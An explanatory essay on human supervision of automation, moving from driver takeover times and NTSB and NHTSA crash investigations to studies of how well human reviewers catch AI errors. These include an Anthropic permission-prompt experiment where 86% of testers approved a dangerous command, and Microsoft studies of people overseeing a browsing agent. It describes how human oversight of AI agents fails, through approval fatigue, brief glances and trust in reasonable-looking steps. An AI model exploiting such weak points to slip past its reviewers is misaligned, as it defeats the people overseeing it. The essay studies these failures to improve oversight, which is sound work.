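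In an earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, Jonas Radlmayr and Klaus Bengler also concluded that longer time budgets produce better takeovers. They considered anything below seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. A later review of 17 studies concluded that ten seconds is adequate. United Nations lane-keeping rules generally require a Level 3 car to wait the same ten seconds for a response before it starts to stop itself.

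#### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find how long a time budget should be. They list 11 experiments whose recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. For the 10 that also measured takeover times, they subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget. Drivers took 2.65 seconds on average, which left a "takeover buffer" of 6.00 seconds for steering, braking and any slowness the designers hadn't predicted.

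This suggests that a safe budget is more than three times as long as an average takeover. But in eight of the 11 experiments, researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they had tested. They might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them, so the six-second buffer may partly reflect which budgets they chose to test.

Another experiment compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below a limit the researchers had set in advance. That is longer than the average takeover.

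Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers first improve as the time budget grows and then gradually get worse. They improve at first because drivers have time to look around before they act. They get worse partly because an early request can feel like a false alarm when the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong, and a driver who ignores it may be in danger later. Very early requests also make driving less comfortable and less efficient, which Liang and colleagues count as part of a worse outcome.

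Liang and colleagues propose the curve for others to test, and its second half has less support than its first. They expect safety to remain high after the peak. In one experiment, older drivers preferred a budget of 45 seconds to one of 15. In another, drivers had budgets of 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds, and the researchers recommended 15.

In that last experiment, drivers also used only a small part of a long time budget before they acted. Their average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, so raising the budget from 11 seconds to 15 didn't make them slower. After a certain point, drivers apparently feel ready and take over.

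Because drivers and situations vary, Liang and colleagues think a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. A driver holding a phone in heavy traffic would then get an earlier request to take over than one watching an empty road. This works only if the car can detect the problem early enough. If its sensors first register an obstacle four seconds away, it can't give the driver ten seconds to take over.

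In these experiments, people given more time made some use of it, at least when they knew that something needed their attention. But the longest time budget was 60 seconds, so the experiments can't show what happens when someone has an hour.

### From the first touch to steady driving

A driver who has just steered or braked is controlling the car, but may not yet know what is happening around it.

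In the Gothenburg study, Pipkorn and colleagues used the "Wizard of Oz" method. The 30 participants, all Volvo employees, sat in the front of a car that seemed to drive itself, while a human driver steered it from the back seat using a hidden second wheel and set of pedals. The participants could read or use their phones until the car sounded a tone and displayed "Autopilot ending". They then had six seconds to press two buttons on the steering wheel.

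The takeover request briefly drew people's eyes away from the road. They were looking at the road 37% of the time when the request came, and 8% of the time one second later. Most of them had looked at the instrument display to find out what the request was for, and after three-quarters of the requests they looked at it at least twice.

Drivers normally had their attention on the road a little over 70% of the time, and they didn't return to that level until about 15 seconds after the request. Practice made no clear difference over the four requests. Pipkorn and colleagues warn that drivers may take over before they are aware of a threat, so pressing the buttons to take over doesn't show that a driver is ready to respond to one.

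A less distracting display might shorten this delay. The participants had to look down for their instructions, and a shrinking bar showed how much time they had left, which gave them a reason to look down again. Spoken instructions might have left their eyes free to watch the road. But some delay seems unavoidable for anyone who has been reading, because understanding traffic takes more than one look.

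Drivers can take even longer to steer steadily. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) presents data from 37 drivers in a University of Leeds simulator. On one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. On another, it switched off whenever they looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

In both cases, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds. They then made many, and their position in the lane varied more. Their steering settled after about 35 to 40 seconds. At 70 mph, a car covers more than a kilometer in that time.

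Drivers did better when they could expect to take over. On the drive where the automation switched off if they weren't watching the road, their eyes kept wandering for up to 40 seconds after they took over. This is hardly surprising, since they were already looking away. By the third time the automation switched off, though, about half had learned to keep it on by watching the road.

Merat and colleagues suggest that 40 seconds might be a "comfortable transition time". The figure describes when drivers' steering stopped changing, and they may be able to brake well for an obstacle before then. The statistical comparison also covered only the first handover on each drive, when drivers had the least practice.

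A more recent simulator study, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), found that steering settled much sooner. Variation in the steering angle stopped changing significantly from one measured period to the next about eight seconds after the takeover began. But steering alone might overstate how far the drivers had recovered, because their skin conductance, which rises with stress and arousal, was still falling in the last period measured, which started at 12 seconds.

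These results can't be combined into a single recovery time, because the researchers measured different things under different conditions. But every estimate is several times longer than the average takeover time, so a driver who steers after three seconds might still not have noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

In theory, the gap should be smaller for Level 2 drivers, because they are supposed to be watching the road and so need only to act. A driver who has been looking at a phone also has to catch up on the traffic, much like the people in Gothenburg.

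### What the experiments leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected used a real car. Simulators let researchers create emergencies without hurting anyone, but participants who know a crash won't be real may feel less need to hurry. Zhang and colleagues think simulators are more reliable for showing which factors slow drivers down than for giving exact times.

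Takeover times have sometimes been shorter in real cars. Liang and colleagues cite data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers that averaged 1.14 seconds. If many of these drivers were professional testers, whose job was to watch the car, ordinary owners might be much slower.

Participants also know they are in a study. Most practice first, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same person drove under more than one condition. Since the second takeover is about a second faster than the first, this repetition lowers the average takeover time. Drivers were also about half a second faster when they could anticipate a request, for example from the weather or because requests came at regular intervals. An owner who has driven for months without a failure has no recent practice and little reason to expect a request.

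Other features of the experiments may make drivers look slower than they would be in practice. Most of the studies Soares and colleagues reviewed that included a secondary task required participants to do it, and some experimenters rewarded them for concentrating on it. A real driver can put down a phone when traffic gets heavy. Nobody knows how far these opposing biases cancel out.

Researchers also leave out information that would help identify dangerous cases. Only eight of the 36 studies reviewed by Soares and colleagues reported how many drivers crashed. Sekadakis found that many studies defined takeovers inconsistently and didn't report how much takeover times varied. Zhang and colleagues ask experimenters to publish every takeover time so that others can study the slowest ones.

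The biggest gap in the evidence concerns drivers who get no request to take over. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues came from takeovers without a request, and only 62 came from Level 2 systems, where drivers must notice failures themselves. The figure of 2.72 seconds therefore mostly describes how long people take to respond to a request.

Even the few experiments without an alert may underestimate how long drivers take to notice that they need to take over, because participants who expect something to happen tend to look for it. On an ordinary drive, a driver may not look up until much later, or at all.

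An alert roughly limits how long a driver takes to notice a problem, because most people hear a loud tone almost immediately. Without an alert, there is no such limit. If a driver is using BlueCruise at highway speed and the system hasn't recognized a stopped car ahead, the driver may brake within a second of seeing the car and still hit it because they saw it too late.

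## Whether drivers who crashed ran out of time

Investigators of crashes involving partial automation usually find that the driver had time to respond but wasn't watching the road. The evidence mostly supports this finding, although some drivers had far less time than others. In San Antonio, the Ford's driver could have looked away for several seconds after the stopped Honda came into view and still braked in time. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another driver using BlueCruise was going so fast that looking away even briefly could have caused a crash.

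### Twelve seconds in San Antonio

The Honda had stopped on a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10. The NTSB found that a driver approaching from behind had a clear view of it from 1,300 feet away (about 400 meters). At 74.7 mph, the Ford took about 12 seconds to cover that distance.

The Ford's driver was using the car's central screen to follow directions to a charging station. BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and issues an alert if the driver looks away from the road for more than five seconds continuously. It alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. These alerts reminded him to watch the road, but they weren't takeover requests and gave him no information about the Honda.

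In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These glances totaled one second and were too short for him to recognize the danger. "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," he told the police. The NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

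He had somewhat less than twelve seconds, because a driver who sees a car doesn't immediately know that it has stopped. At night, the main clue is that the car seems to grow as it gets closer. Traffic was also light, so drivers had little reason to expect a stopped car. The driver of the Chevrolet ahead, who was controlling her own speed, changed lanes so quickly that she may have recognized the danger late too. But she had time to act, and the NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity" to do the same.

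### Five seconds in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at about 72 mph on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph speed limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down in the left lane. The crash killed both of them.

The road curved and passed over a slight rise, so the clear view of the Elantra was shorter, about 524 feet. The Ford covered this distance in about 5 seconds at 71 mph, but would have taken 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

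The Ford's driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired. She had also used cannabis, which may have impaired her further. A photograph from the car's camera, taken two seconds before the crash, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

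Another car may have blocked her view. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. Data from the Ford suggest that the Genesis was already in the center lane two seconds before the crash. Nobody knows when it left the Ford's lane, because the module that tracked vehicles ahead saved data from only the last two seconds.

The NTSB concluded that this driver also had adequate opportunity to respond. But it reasoned that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had enough time, and it listed speeding among the reasons she didn't respond. It didn't find that an attentive driver going 71 mph would have avoided the Elantra.

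### How long the two drivers had to start braking

Because a car needs time to stop, both drivers had less time to react than the sight lines suggest. The figures below are an original calculation from the NTSB's speeds and sight distances. They assume that the car slows at 0.7 g (0.7 times the acceleration due to gravity), which is hard braking on a dry road. For a car traveling at speed *v* and slowing at rate *a*:

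*time left to start braking = (sight distance − v² ÷ 2a) ÷ v*

| | Time in view | Distance needed to stop | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio, 74.7 mph | 11.9 seconds | 266 feet | 9.4 seconds |
| Philadelphia, 71 mph | 5.0 seconds | 241 feet | 2.7 seconds |
| Philadelphia at the 45 mph limit | 7.9 seconds | 97 feet | 6.5 seconds |

Drivers in experiments took 2.7 seconds on average to steer or brake. Subtracting this from the time available gives roughly how long a driver could look away, starting when the stopped car came into view, and still stop in time. In San Antonio, that is 6.7 seconds. In Philadelphia, it is 3.8 seconds at the speed limit and zero at 71 mph. These estimates are probably too high, because most of the drivers in the experiments were responding to an alert.

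The result for San Antonio doesn't depend much on the assumptions. Even if the driver couldn't have told that the Honda had stopped until it was 600 feet away, he would have had about 3 seconds to start braking. When he received his second alert, he still had more than 5 seconds.

The Philadelphia result is more sensitive to the assumed braking rate. If the car had braked at 1 g, which the NTSB considers achievable on a dry, level road, the driver would have had 3.4 seconds. If it had braked at 5 meters per second squared, the gentler rate used in the earlier example of a stopped car, she would have had 1.9 seconds.

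The Genesis could have reduced this time further. Two seconds before the crash, the Ford was 209 feet from the Elantra and needed 241 feet to stop at 0.7 g of braking. If the driver's view opened only then, even instant braking would not have stopped the car in time, but it would have cut the impact speed to about 26 mph. At 45 mph, a driver who first saw the Elantra from the same distance would have had 1.7 seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

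The driver chose her speed, and the car did not limit it. Ford offers a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise works without it, and the NTSB inferred that the feature was off. Even if it had been on, it could still have let her exceed the limit, because drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph over. At 65 mph, she would have had 3.4 seconds to start braking, only slightly more than she had at 71 mph.

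### The Uber crash in Tempe

The driver's job was clearer in an earlier crash. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and Uber employed the person behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. By the time it determined a collision was imminent, avoiding her would have required emergency braking, which Uber had left to the operator. The operator was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about one second before the impact and started to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

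The operator had less time than the car's sensors did. Investigators estimated that an alert operator would have had two to four seconds to detect and avoid Herzberg, the broadcaster KVIA reported. The NTSB found that that time would probably have been enough to prevent the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. KVIA reported that the operator had looked away from the road for 34% of the trip, including 23 times in the last three minutes.

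None of the three drivers had been supervising the car for long. The Tempe car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The San Antonio crash happened in the 26th minute after the driver started the car, and the Philadelphia crash in the 16th, when hands-free mode had been on for less than a minute and a half. So Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring doesn't explain much here. The drivers had turned their attention to a screen or a phone, and probably hadn't worn it out by watching an empty road.

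### How long hazards were visible in Autopilot crashes

Three crashes are too few to show what is typical. The best larger set of crashes comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, which investigated Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes 143 crashes between 2018 and 2022 in which the front of a Tesla hit something in its path. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact:

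| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In just over half of the crashes, then, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. But in 82% of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

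NHTSA's earlier *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene was visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

NHTSA concluded that many of the crashes were avoidable and that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled the system in December 2023. The other 50 crashes in the table are harder to blame on inattention alone. To stop from 70 mph at 0.7 g, a driver has to start braking about 2.3 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the hazard. If the hazard is visible for only two to five seconds, the driver has at most 2.7 seconds to react, and possibly none. Some of these crashes happened at lower speeds, where stopping takes less time,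 and late braking could still have made others less severe.

The table also can't show how much extra time helps, because it includes only crashes. A driver who sees a stopped car from far away and brakes isn't counted. Nobody has published how many hazards Autopilot drivers encountered, but suppose there were 10,000 that were visible for at least ten seconds and 500 that were visible for two to five. Given the crash counts in the table, drivers would have hit 0.19% of the first group and 8.4% of the second. Having more time would have made a crash about 44 times less likely, even though many of the drivers who crashed had plenty of time.

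### Drivers pay less attention as they get used to the system

Drivers may supervise partial automation differently after their first week with it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have jointly studied how drivers' behavior changes over a month.

According to corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), 10 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

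A larger study found a less consistent pattern. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 people who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. Researchers divided them into three groups because the car's software changed during the project. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third didn't, but its drivers were already distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. All three groups did other things more often with Pilot Assist than without it.

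In another study that IIHS reports, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Autopilot reminded them to pay attention when it didn't detect their hands on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the number of reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, but the number that escalated to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how to make the reminders stop. They also looked away and did other things around the time of an alert more often than before.

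David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will do exactly what the car trains them to do, even if it teaches them that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". One person accounted for 12 of the 16 times Autopilot locked drivers out for ignoring its warnings, so the average driver may not be the main concern.

These studies suggest that practice with a system can make a driver worse at supervising it, though they were small, followed drivers for no more than a month, and measured distraction rather than crashes. The San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new and had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation.

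### What driver monitoring misses

Carmakers try to solve this problem by monitoring the driver, but their systems measure only a few signs of attention. Ford's system classified the driver as attentive in the last five seconds before both BlueCruise crashes.

In San Antonio, the problem was the system's five-second timer. It restarted whenever the driver looked at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, so a driver could alternate between long looks at the screen and brief looks at the road without getting an alert.

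In Philadelphia, the system apparently recorded looking at a phone as looking at the road. NTSB investigators tested this by asking another driver to sit in the same position and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. Ford didn't design the system to detect impairment, so it couldn't have detected that the driver who crashed had been drinking.

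Steering wheel sensors provide even less information. In the 11 crashes into emergency and maintenance vehicles for which NHTSA had detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no alert until the last minute, if at all. The sensors also lead to warnings for drivers who are already doing what the car asks. In the IIHS study of Tesla drivers, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

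Better monitoring is possible. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, a car must alert the driver when they have looked away for three seconds. It must also detect when shorter glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within a 30-second period, and the count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to restart it. The NTSB has recommended that Ford detect repeated short glances away from the road and phones in front of the driver.

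However, stricter monitoring can't make up for a very short time budget. Suppose a driver in Philadelphia had looked away just as the Elantra came into view. At 71 mph, an alert three seconds later would have come too late for the driver to brake to a stop. At 45 mph, the driver would still have had 3.5 seconds to start braking.

### Too little attention or too little time

One interpretation of these crashes is that the drivers had enough time but were inattentive. The San Antonio crash is the clearest example. The driver had more than nine seconds to start braking, two alerts and a well-lit road, and the driver ahead avoided the same car. The 59 Autopilot crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds also mostly fit this interpretation.

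A different interpretation is that people inevitably look away sometimes, and a short time budget makes an ordinary lapse fatal. In Horrey and Wickens's simulator study of glances at a display, which the NTSB also cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead when drivers looked up. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. That half-second difference in response time would hardly have mattered in San Antonio.

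The disagreement is partly about what to expect of drivers. Investigators ask what an attentive driver could have done. This is a sensible way to establish whether a crash was physically avoidable, but it can make a system look safer than it is if few people can stay attentive while using it. Speaking as chair of the NTSB in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, Jennifer Homendy called humans "poorly suited for automation monitoring tasks". She said she avoids lane-centering in her own car because she knows she will get distracted. NHTSA likewise called drivers' misuse of Autopilot "foreseeable".

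The Philadelphia crash only partly fits the second interpretation. The time budget was very short, but driving drunk while apparently using a phone isn't an ordinary lapse, and this driver might have hit the Elantra even at 45 mph. A lower speed could still have helped, because the driver's car also needed time to respond. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and automatic brakes would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the harm.

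Some drivers may not act even when they have time and are paying attention. The NTSB cites research in which drivers saw a hazard but expected the car to deal with it. More time wouldn't necessarily change that expectation.

The evidence favors the first interpretation for most of the crashes with long sight lines, and a mixture of the two for the rest. More time makes a lapse less dangerous if the person eventually looks for long enough to understand the problem. An AI reviewer with an hour to check an agent's work can answer a message or have lunch and still catch a mistake. But the San Antonio driver looked back at the road three times in his last five seconds, never for more than 0.4 seconds. Having an hour won't help a reviewer who makes much the same mistake by glancing at a document and clicking "approve".

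## Whether reviewers catch more errors when they have longer

People catch more of an AI system's mistakes when they have longer to look, at least if they know enough to recognize the mistakes. In one experiment, people rejected 48% of wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds for each, and 67% when they had 25. But people don't always look carefully, even when they have time. When 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt, 86% approved it.

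Some of these experiments used simple AI systems from several years ago, and others only simulated AI. They are still useful because they measured people, whose attention spans don't get longer when they review a newer model, even though it may make fewer mistakes.

### What fifteen more seconds can do

Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. Participants saw ten facts about each student, such as their absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction. They had practiced on 15 other students and learned the right answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, which was an exaggeration.

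Participants then judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. They couldn't move on until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by answering quickly. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

The true benefit could be much smaller or somewhat larger, since each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit and the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second. Only 15 of the 47 participants said they frequently used all of their time.

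Participants rejected about 10% of the other 28 predictions at every time limit, so the extra time didn't make them reject predictions indiscriminately. The published figures imply that seven of those 28 were also wrong, because of the AI system's own errors. Even if every objection was justified, participants caught fewer than half of the seven, and the extra time doesn't seem to have helped. They knew no more about these students than the AI system did, so they had little basis for correcting it.

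Rastogi and colleagues explain the benefit of time by anchoring, the tendency to start from a suggested answer and stop adjusting it once the result seems plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people in a hurry stop sooner.

But more time may not be enough to overcome an anchor. In another experiment by the same researchers, 479 participants knew three facts about each student that the AI system didn't, which gave them a chance to correct it. When the AI system was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, participants who had 25 seconds got 37.5% of cases right, and those who had about 18 seconds got 36.4% right. People who had 25 seconds and saw no AI prediction got 61.8% of these cases right. Seeing a wrong prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and having seven more seconds raised it by about one point.

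The value of extra time also depends on how often the AI system is right. For a yes-or-no decision, Rastogi and colleagues divide the accuracy of a person working with AI into two parts:

*accuracy = (share of right answers accepted × share of answers that are right) + (share of wrong answers rejected × share of answers that are wrong)*

Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time. If extra time leads its reviewer to reject 67% of wrong answers instead of 48%, overall accuracy rises by 0.95 percentage points. If the reviewer also rejects one more of every hundred right answers, that gain disappears. The extra time may still be worthwhile, because approving a wrong answer can do far more damage than rejecting a right one.

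### Deadlines and enforced waits

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people played doctors who prescribe medicine to sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. In one experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two on-screen timers, one for the session and one for each puzzle.

Some participants saw an AI recommendation before they decided, and others saw it only after making an initial choice. With the timers on, people who saw the recommendation first worked faster than the other groups and followed more of the wrong recommendations. Without the timers, these differences didn't appear.

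In a separate experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared and disappeared every five minutes. Once people had worked under time pressure, they behaved much the same after the timers were gone. If a company removes a review deadline, its reviewers may therefore keep working to the old one, at least for a while.

People also differed in how they used the AI system's help. Those who followed a lot of wrong advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. Among participants who got a mixture of kinds of help, Swaroop and colleagues found that those who relied on the AI system less were more accurate than either people alone or the AI system alone, while those who relied on it more were not.

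Making people wait is a cruder way to slow them down. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong. Some participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared. Others had to choose an ingredient themselves before seeing the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

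With these three designs combined, people choosing which ingredient to remove followed 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. When the suggestion was wrong, they chose the correct ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8%. People who had no AI help got 49% right on the same questions.

These results don't show how much the 30-second wait helped by itself, because the three designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The designs also didn't significantly change accuracy across all the questions, including those where the AI system was right.

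Buçinca and colleagues expected the wait to work by giving people time to form their own answer, which they could then compare with the suggestion. If it does work this way, 30 seconds before the suggestion may help more than 30 seconds after it, when the suggestion has already anchored their judgment.

A long review isn't necessarily a good one either. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotated clinical notes with AI help. The annotators spent longer on cases the AI got wrong, but were still less accurate on those than on cases it got right. They may have sensed a problem without being able to find it.

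### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Reviewing an agent often means deciding whether to let it act. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor had recruited for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.)

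Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. By subtraction, both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's results didn't change with session length.

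The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands. If they had kept refusing at that rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Each tester also saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click "Yes" from the beginning.

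The test environment was artificial, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been keen to finish. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

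So the experiment is better evidence that permission prompts can fail badly than of how often they fail in ordinary work. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, found the basic conclusion convincing and wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real". But he pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

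Anthropic didn't report how long the testers spent on each prompt. But reading one command doesn't take long, so lack of time seems unlikely to explain so many approvals.

#### Why people reject more plans than prompts

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This difference alone doesn't show that people catch more problems in plans because they spend longer reading them.

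Anthropic's figures on plans and permission prompts can't show whether reviewers catch more errors when they have longer, because Anthropic didn't report how long people spent on either, and rejecting a plan doesn't mean finding an error in it. A developer may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something. Plans also tend to arrive before the work starts, when the developer is still thinking about what they want. Most permission prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

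Even a 3% rejection rate doesn't show whether people are rejecting the right commands. Suppose three commands in a hundred are dangerous. A developer who refuses those three has the same rejection rate as one who refuses three safe commands and approves the dangerous ones. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would have to give people the same plans for different lengths of time, and know in advance which plans contained errors.

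### Looking for errors and still missing them

The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no particular reason to expect a dangerous command. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran each study with 12 employees of a large technology company.

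In one study, participants ran several tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the assigned tasks ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the official website.

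For another study, the researchers designed three ways to summarize what the agent had done. Participants judged whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. The table shows how they did when the answer was wrong.

| Type of summary | Errors caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
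| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

Participants caught the most errors with the summary that took them longest. But they also did better with the short text than with the flowchart, even though the short text took about two-thirds as long. The comparison is rough because each summary came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price.

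The researchers then built an interface that linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's full log. Twelve new participants each checked four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. But they were hardly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

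When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the rows of green check marks may have contributed, since some marked requirements that the agent hadn't met.

People who missed errors looked for about as long as people who caught them. With the ordinary interface, those who missed the error spent 252 seconds on average, and those who caught it spent 271. With the new interface, the averages were 234 and 230 seconds. The five-minute limit kept these times close together, so the study can't show what people would do with an hour. With only 12 participants, it also can't rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy.

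How people used the time seems to have mattered more than how much they had. They often checked things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. For example, checking that the agent multiplied a ticket price correctly won't reveal that it looked up the wrong price.

Programmers can take a similar shortcut by relying on tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at Microsoft. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review, and some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test is a quick and often sensible check, but it catches only the problems someone thought to test for.

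### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Half of the answers in Microsoft's last experiment were wrong. People wouldn't keep using an agent at work if it failed that often. But as an agent improves, its remaining errors may become harder to catch, because people are more likely to miss rare ones.

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

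*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) tested this with dashboard-camera videos. Participants saw each scene for a third of a second and reported whether it contained a hazard a driver would have to respond to, such as a pedestrian in the road. They missed 18% of the hazards when half of the scenes contained one, and 40% when only 4% of the scenes did.

In another of their experiments, 32 people missed 37% of hazards when one scene in ten contained a hazard, and 57% when one in a hundred did. Each person saw only five hazards at the lower rate, so the 57% figure is imprecise. The researchers had warned half of the participants that "if you don't find it often, you often don't find it," but the warning made no significant difference.

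Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalyzed the data using other drivers' ratings of how dangerous each scene was. Severe hazards were easier to see, but when participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they still missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%.

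#### Seeing an error and being willing to report it

Psychologists divide this kind of judgment into two parts. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a hazard from an ordinary scene. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they report one. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of hazards people report) and the false alarm rate (the share of safe scenes they call hazardous):

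*sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

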